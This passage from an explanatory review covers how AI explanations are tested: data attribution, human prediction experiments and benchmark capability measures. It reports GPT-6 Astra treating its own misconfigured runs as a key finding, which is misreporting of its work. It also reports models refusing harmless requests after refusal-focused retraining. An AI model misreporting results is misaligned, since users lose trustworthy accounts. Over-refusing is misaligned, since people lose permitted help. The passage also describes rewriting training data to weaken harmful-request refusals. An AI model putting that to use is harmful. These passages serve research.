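Sindlinger and colleagues used real text instead of invented facts. They trained small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained new versions without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern. The patterns included reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. If the full model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one and the one trained without those sentences did not, they concluded that the full model had learned the pattern from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

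Removing the sentences worked well for most of the grammar but poorly for facts. In the largest model, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, and some that mentioned only the rarer name. Across all the facts that the training text supported, these deletions lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. In the Wikipedia model, only 261 of 3,221 such facts went from known to unknown, and the researchers tested attribution on those.

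The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the same pattern. The best figure was 51% for both question word order and words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was 35% with a general collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. Keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns because it could look for words such as "himself", but it did worse than influence functions on facts.

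These figures somewhat overstate how well influence functions work. The researchers ranked each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct test sentence than the incorrect one, and a user explaining a real output may not have such a pair. When they used only the correct sentence, the rankings for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore" no longer reliably revealed the pattern. They also trained only one model of each kind, and influence estimates can vary between training runs.

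A sentence outside the removed set may still have helped the model learn the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For the grammatical patterns, most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the pattern were related to it in a similar way.

The results for facts would be harder for a user to interpret. With K-FAC and Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Someone who asked why the model says that Paris is the capital of France would mostly see sentences that mention Paris or France but not both. Some results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a scaling step that favours very short texts. Such a list may accurately reflect what changed the model's weights, but users expect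 to see a source for the fact.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Developers may care more about how to change a behaviour than about where it came from. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) studied how readily four language models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to rank the examples in each model's fine-tuning data, then selected the 2.5% that should encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% that should discourage it most. One example in the first group asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that she is fictional.

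For each group, they retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. They kept the order of the training data fixed and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. This is a difficulty for influence functions, because their formula describes the effect of changing an example's weight. Rewriting the responses as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

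The experiment was repeated on one model's refusals of dangerous requests, which the HarmBench test measures. The original model scored 0.841. Deleting the training examples that most encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the most encouraging examples to comply with the requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On another test, the scores for selected and random examples were almost the same, at 0.334 and 0.346, so selection does not always matter. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

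Influence functions therefore seem better at finding places where new responses would change a behaviour than at finding examples whose removal would prevent it. A list of such places is useful to developers, but it would mislead a regulator who read it as a list of causes.

### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods that measure the same thing should rank training documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap.

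The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when the two methods were in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. This pattern varied little across models.

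The methods disagreed partly because they treat different things as similar. Keyword search often matched documents because they shared standard instructions. Methods that compare gradients or internal states sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's training data ended. These have no topic in common, but in both cases the model is responding to a request that it cannot or should not fulfil directly.

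Checking whether methods agree does not show which of them are right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports what they want to claim about a model's data. Both sides in a dispute over whose documents shaped an output should therefore settle on a method before they see its results.

### Behaviour with no small source

Planted tests assume that a small, identifiable set of examples or features is responsible. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared a case where this assumption held with several where it may not have.

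The training data for the planted case combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Each method then ranked the examples by how responsible they were for the harmful answers, and the model was retrained without that method's top 6,000.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
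|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal states | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

Every method beat random removal. Comparing internal states removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced the harm more, so the number of planted examples a method recovers can understate its usefulness.

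Rosser and Lee then applied these methods to ordinary chatbot habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of the fine-tuning examples. For most habits, this reduced the behavior no more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use them less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits, though some appeared less strongly.

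They suspect that the model had acquired many of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant would bring them out. If so, no short list of fine-tuning examples could explain them. Their experiment used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, so it doesn't rule out better results on a full training run. Refusal was the main exception, and removing the top-ranked examples did reduce it. Luo and colleagues found little effect from deleting examples of refusal, but they deleted a much smaller share of the data.

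Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* that open-ended text can combine facts and styles from many places, so there may be no correct passage to find. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on literary books, generated sentences with each, and then took one more training step on the passages their method ranked highest. For Wikipedia, the top passage changed the probability of the generated sentence by 134% on average, while the top 20 together changed it by only 77%. For the books, the change grew from 98% with one passage to 471% with 20. This fits their view that many passages contribute to a style, whereas a fact may depend on a few.

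The planted cues used to test heatmaps have similar limits. Adebayo and colleagues chose cues that occupy a definite part of the image, so they would know what the correct heatmap looked like, and kept only models that followed the cue more than 85% of the time. A real classifier may rely slightly on dozens of features, none of which would stand out on a heatmap. A developer who sees nothing suspicious can't tell whether the model is sound or its flaw is spread across too many features to be visible.

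## Experiments on whether people can predict the model

Cardozo and colleagues found that explanations can contain information that software detects and people miss. A test without human readers therefore can't establish that an explanation helps people. To find out, researchers often measure simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

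*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. For example, the lender could explain some of its decisions to our applicant, then ask her to predict its decision for a stranger who earns 40 and owes 12, or for herself if she owed only 15. She could work out from the loan formula that the lender would approve the stranger and still refuse her, but she would have to guess if she had seen only Ana's and Ben's applications.

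Researchers can compare a person's prediction with what the model actually does. Asking people whether they understand the model would be easier, but Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) point out in *Features of Explainability* that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms. An explanation may therefore make them feel better informed without teaching them anything.

Predicting a model's answer is different from getting the task right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, counts a prediction as successful if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A bird expert who ignored the explanations would fail on the photographs the classifier got wrong.

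If the model is usually right, the expert would still get a high score. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a model that predicted people's incomes and was right 83% of the time, so anyone who knew the true answers could have predicted 83% of its outputs without an explanation. They therefore chose test cases on which the model was right only half the time. They also measured how well people predicted the model from examples without explanations, to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing cases.

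Someone who predicts a model well may still make poor decisions with it or misjudge which tasks it can do, and researchers test for these problems separately.

### Rules and examples for insulin advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most direct comparisons of the two kinds of explanation. The participants were Dutch adults without diabetes, who imagined having type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system advised them to take more or less than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and the temperature, one of which determined the advice.

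The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. A rule-based explanation gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed, such as a temperature of 30 °C. An example-based explanation described a past situation similar to the present one, in which the same advice had proved correct, and another in which different advice had proved correct.

The first experiment had 45 participants in three equal groups, which received rules, examples or no explanation. Participants went through 18 situations with the system's advice and their group's explanation, if it had one. They then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, predicted the system's advice for each and picked the factor they thought would decide it.

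People who had seen rules were significantly better at picking the decisive factor than people who had seen examples or no explanation. Examples gave no significant advantage over no explanation. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice, which is surprising, since the rules stated the thresholds outright.

The task may have been too easy to show a difference. Even without explanations, people picked the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Van der Waa and colleagues add that more practice might have helped the people who saw examples, because it takes time to infer a threshold from cases. Most participants who received explanations said they found them hard to apply to new situations.

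Participants also rated how well they understood the system, and those who saw rules gave higher ratings than those who saw no explanation. But across all participants, the ratings had a correlation of −0.007 with success at predicting the advice and a non-significant correlation of 0.19 with success at picking the decisive factor. If the researchers had relied on the ratings, they would have concluded that the rules improved people's understanding of the system in general, when the rules had only helped people pick the decisive factor.

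For the second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited 45 other people and gave them a system that made mistakes. For instance, the correct dose was higher than usual above 26 °C, but the system applied this rule only above 31 °C. In each of 18 learning situations, participants saw the advice, chose a dose, and then found out whether they were right. The advice was correct in 12 of these situations. In the 30 test situations, they again chose a dose with the help of the advice and any explanation they were given.

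Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, even though people had seen it fail one time in three. The evidence is stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049), and the analysis excluded one person in the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Rules and examples did not differ significantly. Neither led to significantly more correct decisions than no explanation, and people's confidence that they could tell good advice from bad was almost unrelated to how often they decided correctly.

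The examples were probably persuasive because each one described times when the system's advice had proved correct. A lender would make the same impression if it showed applicants only the past borrowers it had judged correctly, however often it misjudged others.

### House prices, incomes and film reviews

Examples did better in a house-price experiment in *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018). LEAFAGE fits a linear surrogate near one input, as LIME does. It then uses the surrogate's weights to find similar training cases, much as the lender weighted income and debt before comparing our applicant with Ana and Ben. The researchers recruited 114 people online and analysed responses from the 86 who passed attention checks. Participants saw five features of a house and a model's estimate of whether its value was high or low. They then predicted the model's estimate for a similar house.

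| Explanation | How well people felt they understood (1 to 5) | Average score for predicting the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

People who saw similar houses predicted the model significantly better than people who saw feature importance, but not significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Feature importance made predictions significantly worse than no explanation did, even though it made people feel they understood the model better.

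The experiment's design probably contributed to this. Adhikari and colleagues measured each feature's importance by the absolute size of its contribution, so a bar on the chart showed that living area mattered but not whether more of it raised or lowered the estimate. Participants complained that they could not tell what value of a feature would change the prediction. The example-based explanation listed five similar houses that the model rated high and five that it rated low. The test house was also similar, so people could look for the closest match in the tables.

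Hase and Bansal tested more methods under stricter conditions. Their participants, 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model used a table of features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether an excerpt from a film review was positive.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted its outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an altered input, first without an explanation of its output for the original input, and then with one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

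| Explanation | Tables | Text | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on tabular data and the prototypes' change on altered inputs are statistically significant, each with a margin of error of about nine points. The table contains 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance even if none of the explanations worked, so both results need repeating. Combining all four explanations did no better than the best single one, perhaps because the students had too much to read.

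The prototype condition also tested more than examples, because students saw the most similar training case together with scores for the features that made it similar. The method required its own neural network, so these students were predicting a different model from the students who saw LIME.

One altered review shows how an explanation can help. The model classed the original, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which suggested that the output would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or prototypes, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six before.

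In another review, the anchor for a positive output was the word "bittersweet", which the altered version replaced with "teary". The anchor no longer applied, so it gave the students no information about the new output, which was negative.

The students rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not predict whether the students answered correctly. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

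### Predicting one unit inside a network

Researchers also use images to explain what the parts of a network respond to. A unit in an image network produces a number, called its activation, which is high when a picture contains whatever the unit detects. To make a "feature visualisation", software starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. A simpler approach is to show the photographs that activate the unit most.

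*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural photographs with synthetic images as explanations of a network's units. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, and people experienced with such networks did no better than beginners. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

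These scores are high, partly because the researchers paired photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activation. The result favours real cases over constructed ones, but both explanations consist of images, so the experiment doesn't compare examples with a description of the model.

The advantage of photographs disappeared when members of the same team changed the task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different area covered by a square. They asked 323 people recruited online which copy would activate the unit more. Accuracy was between 66% and 68% with each kind of reference image and 60% without any. Photographs still did better when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task online, so the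 use of online participants does not explain the difference.

People can choose between two whole photographs by looking for the one that resembles the references, but to choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph, they need to know which part of the picture matters. If every reference photograph shows a dog's face, they can't tell whether the unit responds to the face or only to the eyes. Synthetic images were no more useful than photographs in this test, although their supporters had expected them to isolate the relevant part.

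### Why the results differ

Whether the test input is new or altered matters, but neither version always favours examples. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained cases, and some said this was difficult. Prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, where students had the explanation in front of them. This suggests that people use examples best when they can compare them directly with the case in question. People also had to rely on memory in the insulin experiment, and examples did not help them predict. In the house price experiment, close matches were available. But a similar example may not tell people enough when they have to work out the effect of a small change, as with the covered photographs.

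The number of features affects how well people can predict a model, even when they can see the whole formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total, using linear models of New York apartment prices. In the first two experiments, people guessed a model's predicted price. One model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while another used eight features, and some participants could see the weights. The two models' rounded predictions were identical for the typical apartments in the test.

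People guessed most accurately when they saw the weights of the two-feature model and least accurately when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model, doing worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail overwhelmed them. A lender could therefore publish a complete and faithful formula and leave applicants less able to predict its decisions.

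The type of feature matters too. Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features, including weight and the number of drinks. People saw 40 cases with feedback, then predicted another 40 without it. During the first 40, one group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have passed if he had drunk one unit less. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit.

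Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the group that received causes 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. Warren and colleagues found larger differences between features than between groups. People were better at predictions that focused on gender or on whether the person had eaten than on weight or the length of the drinking session, and they improved with practice only on the first two. Gender and whether the person had eaten have two values each, while the cases contained 60 different session lengths. If this carries over to lending, applicants may find it easier to learn the effect of having a guarantor than the effect of their exact debts.

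Text is harder for a different reason, which is that its features change from case to case. In a table, every person has an income and an age, so a weight learned from one case is often useful for the next, but the weight for "bittersweet" is little help with a review that doesn't contain the word. This may be why LIME helped on tables and hardly at all on text. The students also saw signed weights and the model's output, whereas the house buyers saw importance without a direction, so the two studies' results don't really conflict on feature attribution.

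*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) reports better results on text, with a model that rates how similar two sentences are. The 41 participants predicted the model's rating using either important words or analogies, which are other pairs of sentences that are related in a similar way. The best version of each did about equally well, and both beat simpler methods. Which simpler method came closest depended on sentence length. But participants who saw important words also saw the surrogate's estimate for the same pair, so they could do well by copying it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by keeping explained cases out of their forward test.

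### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace the participants with software. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to predict the behavior of the model being explained, and scores each type of explanation by how much it raises the second model's accuracy. Other researchers give the explanations to a general-purpose language model and ask it to make the predictions.

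In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 such models on adaptations of five human studies. They compared each model's ranking of the explanations with people's ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average correlation was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across the five studies.

They argue that a stand-in can get the order right even if its scores are wrong, just as two badly calibrated thermometers can still show which room is warmer. The order is certain to survive if

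|error for explanation A − error for explanation B| < |human score for A − human score for B|

where each error is the gap between the stand-in's average score and the human average. In Warren and colleagues' study, counterfactuals beat causes by 2.2 points. A stand-in that overrated causes by three points more than it overrated counterfactuals would reverse the order.

That study is the only one of the five in which people had to learn to predict a system. The orders from 13 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human order, and eight matched it exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only three conditions, a random order matches exactly one time in six and correlates positively half the time. The models may also respond in similar ways, so they can't be counted as 14 independent confirmations. The human order is uncertain too, because two of the three differences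 between conditions were not significant, but Kenny and colleagues treated it as fixed when calculating their confidence intervals. They also gave the models invented data in place of the alcohol formula, which the models had probably seen in training, so people and models did different tasks.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the more basic problem that language models can predict well while largely ignoring the explanations. In its experiments, language models stood in for people and predicted the outputs of text classifiers, on test cases that each classifier got right half the time. A language model that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 without any examples or explanations, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

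Explanations usually did little to help the stand-ins predict the model. For a classifier of occupations, one method explained "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another explained it with "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet the stand-ins scored the same with both. Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the stand-ins could not rely as much on solving the task themselves.

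Hiding the names of the classes is supposed to force a language model standing in for a person to use the explanations. When Poché and colleagues tried this, the highest-scoring explanation was a fake one that only revealed which hidden class was which, and so contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend that researchers include a fake explanation like this in every such test, use several language models, and choose more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

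Kenny and colleagues suggest using stand-ins to decide which explanations are worth testing on people, not to replace human participants. That seems reasonable when the explanations differ greatly, such as a counterfactual and no explanation. But in most of the human experiments, the gap between model-based and example-based explanations was too small or uncertain for a stand-in to show which works better.

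## Explaining what a model can and cannot do

The loan formula lets our applicant predict whom the lender will approve, but not which of those people will repay. Someone who has tested a model against the correct answers can explain to users what it can do, either by showing examples of its successes and failures or by describing what it is good and bad at. Such a description is model-based only in a loose sense, since it summarises test results and doesn't explain how the model works.

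### Generalising from a few answers

In the online game QuickDraw, people sketch an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 1,150 players. Both kinds consisted of drawings from the network's training data. "Normative" explanations showed typical drawings of the object the player was trying to draw, and "comparative" explanations showed similar drawings of other objects.

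When the network failed to recognise a sketch, players who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated its capability higher. Comparative drawings did not always improve players' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised players.

The network had just failed to recognise players' sketches, and showing players typical drawings did not make it any better at recognising them. The typical drawings may have led players to blame their own drawing for the failure. A higher rating is only an improvement if players had been underrating the network, and we can't tell from the ratings whether they had been. A developer who wants users to think well of a system therefore has a reason to show them typical cases, even if the system works poorly.

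Judging capability matters more with language models, because users choose the tasks themselves. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks.

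Most randomly paired questions did not change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. If one pair had changed people's beliefs and another had not, BERT gave the first a higher score 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

People often revised their beliefs about what a model could do in ways that were reasonable but wrong. After Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about consumer spending, participants became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in a football puzzle but failed an almost identical puzzle.

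Vafa and colleagues show how a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one when users misjudge what it can do. Suppose the weaker model can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has tried the weaker model may give it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. If she decides that the stronger model can do all mathematics, she may give it all three kinds of question. If these are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

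To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them. If b is a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, then

score = b if the answer is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

Each model's overall score is the sum of its individual scores divided by the highest possible sum. α sets the penalty for mistakes. It is 1 for a user who relies on the model whenever she is at least 50% sure it is right, and 99 for one who has to be 99% sure. Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the highest overall score when α was 1 (0.569) and the lowest when α was 99 (0.379).

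The second result is weaker than it sounds. With α at 99, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The beliefs were BERT's estimates, and no participant gave a model any work. When α is 99, the score also depends almost entirely on questions that the model got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total removes most of the credit for making fewer mistakes. For every model, the scores imply that people would have put the chance of a correct answer at slightly over 60%, on average, on questions the model then got wrong. This suggests that people overestimate strong and weak models about equally on the questions those models get wrong.

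In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the unevenness in the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. To introduce the model to readers, he asked it to create the most impressive thing it could. A showcase like this shows that a model can do something once, but not how often it would succeed.

A few examples reveal little about a model's reliability, even if they are chosen at random. A model that fails 26% of the time will get all ten of ten random tasks right about one time in twenty. A user who has seen ten successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

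### Cases that show where to be careful

Examples can be more useful when they are drawn from cases like the one the user is dealing with. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for a neural network that sorts heartbeats on an electrocardiogram into normal beats and three irregular types. The network classified 98.3% of 20,284 test beats correctly, which leaves about 345 errors. A physician can't tell from the percentage whether the network is likely to have misclassified the beat she is looking at.

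The interface shows the beat's nearest neighbours in the training data, as the network represents them, along with their types. The physician can overlay the neighbours to compare their shapes. She can also edit the beat in medically meaningful ways and see whether the output changes.

Fourteen physicians thought aloud while they used this interface and another that showed feature importance. With feature importance, they often convinced themselves that wrong outputs were right. Some abandoned their first assessment and looked for details that would justify the network's answer. When they saw neighbours of mixed types, they could judge whether the beat was ambiguous or the network had failed to learn the difference between the types. They used the editor to check whether the network's behaviour made clinical sense.

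These are observations of a small group, and the interface both showed neighbours and let physicians query the network directly, so the neighbours may not account for all of the benefit. Still, the interface gave physicians evidence of possible failure, which QuickDraw's typical drawings did not.

Before people start using a system, organisations can also teach them when to rely on it. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues) proposes doing this with interactive examples, because earlier studies found that people relied too much on wrong outputs. A trainer could instead describe the kinds of case the system handles badly.

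Suppose the loan model misjudges 24% of self-employed applicants and 4% of everyone else, and one applicant in ten is self-employed, so its overall error rate is 6%. A loan officer who studies ten random past cases has only a 22% chance of seeing it misjudge a self-employed applicant. If the trainer picks two such errors to show her, she may still draw the wrong lesson. She might think the applicants' age caused the errors, or that the model is always wrong about the self-employed, when it judges 76% of them correctly.

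A sentence giving the error rate for self-employed applicants would prevent both mistakes. But someone must first think to check that group, and some weak spots, such as an unusual heartbeat shape, are hard to put into words. A trainer who has found a weak spot should probably state the error rate and then show a few cases, including some the model got right.

The officer also needs to know her own error rate. If she misjudges 30% of self-employed applicants, she should usually still follow the model, even though it does worst on this group.

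### One score and the work behind it

The shortest description of a model's capability is a single number, such as its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it.

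Epoch also gave these two models and four others tasks from its staff's work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard on any task. A manager who saw only the index would have expected the two leading models to be about equally useful.

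Splitting the index by subject helps a little. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, compares two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a coding assistant by the overall score would have picked the model that did worse on coding benchmarks.

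*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work. Benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In an October round of the same exercise, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment.

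The graded work also showed how the models failed. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style. A user who knows about the first case learns to check the setup of the next experiment, which she would not learn from a score of 65%.

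However, the October round had only 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in that month's *Epoch Brief*. With so few, the average depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. A company that does different work might find a smaller gap between two models, or none.

The 65% is also easy to misread, because it is the share of grading requirements that the work met, not the share of tasks that met all of them. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. If each task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, the model will average 95% but meet all ten on only about 60% of tasks.

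The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, with no credit for partial success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. This percentage is not comparable with Epoch's because the projects and models differ, but readers of either need to know whether half-finished work counts.

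### Ability profiles

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, replace the single score with 18 numbers, one for each of 18 abilities. They build the profile as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each test question and rates how much of each ability it demands, from 0 to 5 or more, using written descriptions of the levels. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person.
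2. The researchers run the model they want to describe on 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks.
3. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. They compare the model's abilities with the demands of a new task.

The curve in the third step has roughly the form

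probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (demand − ability)))

where s sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. In the 2025 preprint of this work, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The preprint also gives an imaginary model with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The prediction is failure, and the explanation is that the second ability falls short.

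A profile of a model's abilities can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although the designers of both said they tested mathematical reasoning. The model's ability levels were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while OlymMATH Hard requires around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored about the same on the science test GPQA (59.1%) as on the easier version of OlymMATH (61.8%), because GPQA requires less reasoning but more scientific knowledge.

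Benchmark names do not reliably describe what a model can do. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark's questions varied widely in how much they demanded of the abilities it was meant to measure, and demanded little of other abilities. No benchmark did well on both. One set of civil service exam questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, met their criteria for measuring knowledge of the applied and social sciences but not for measuring logic.

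### How well profiles predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a forest of decision trees on a model's past results to predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly. The forest's inputs were the question's 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers scored the forest as they had scored BERT in the experiment on people's beliefs, by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong.

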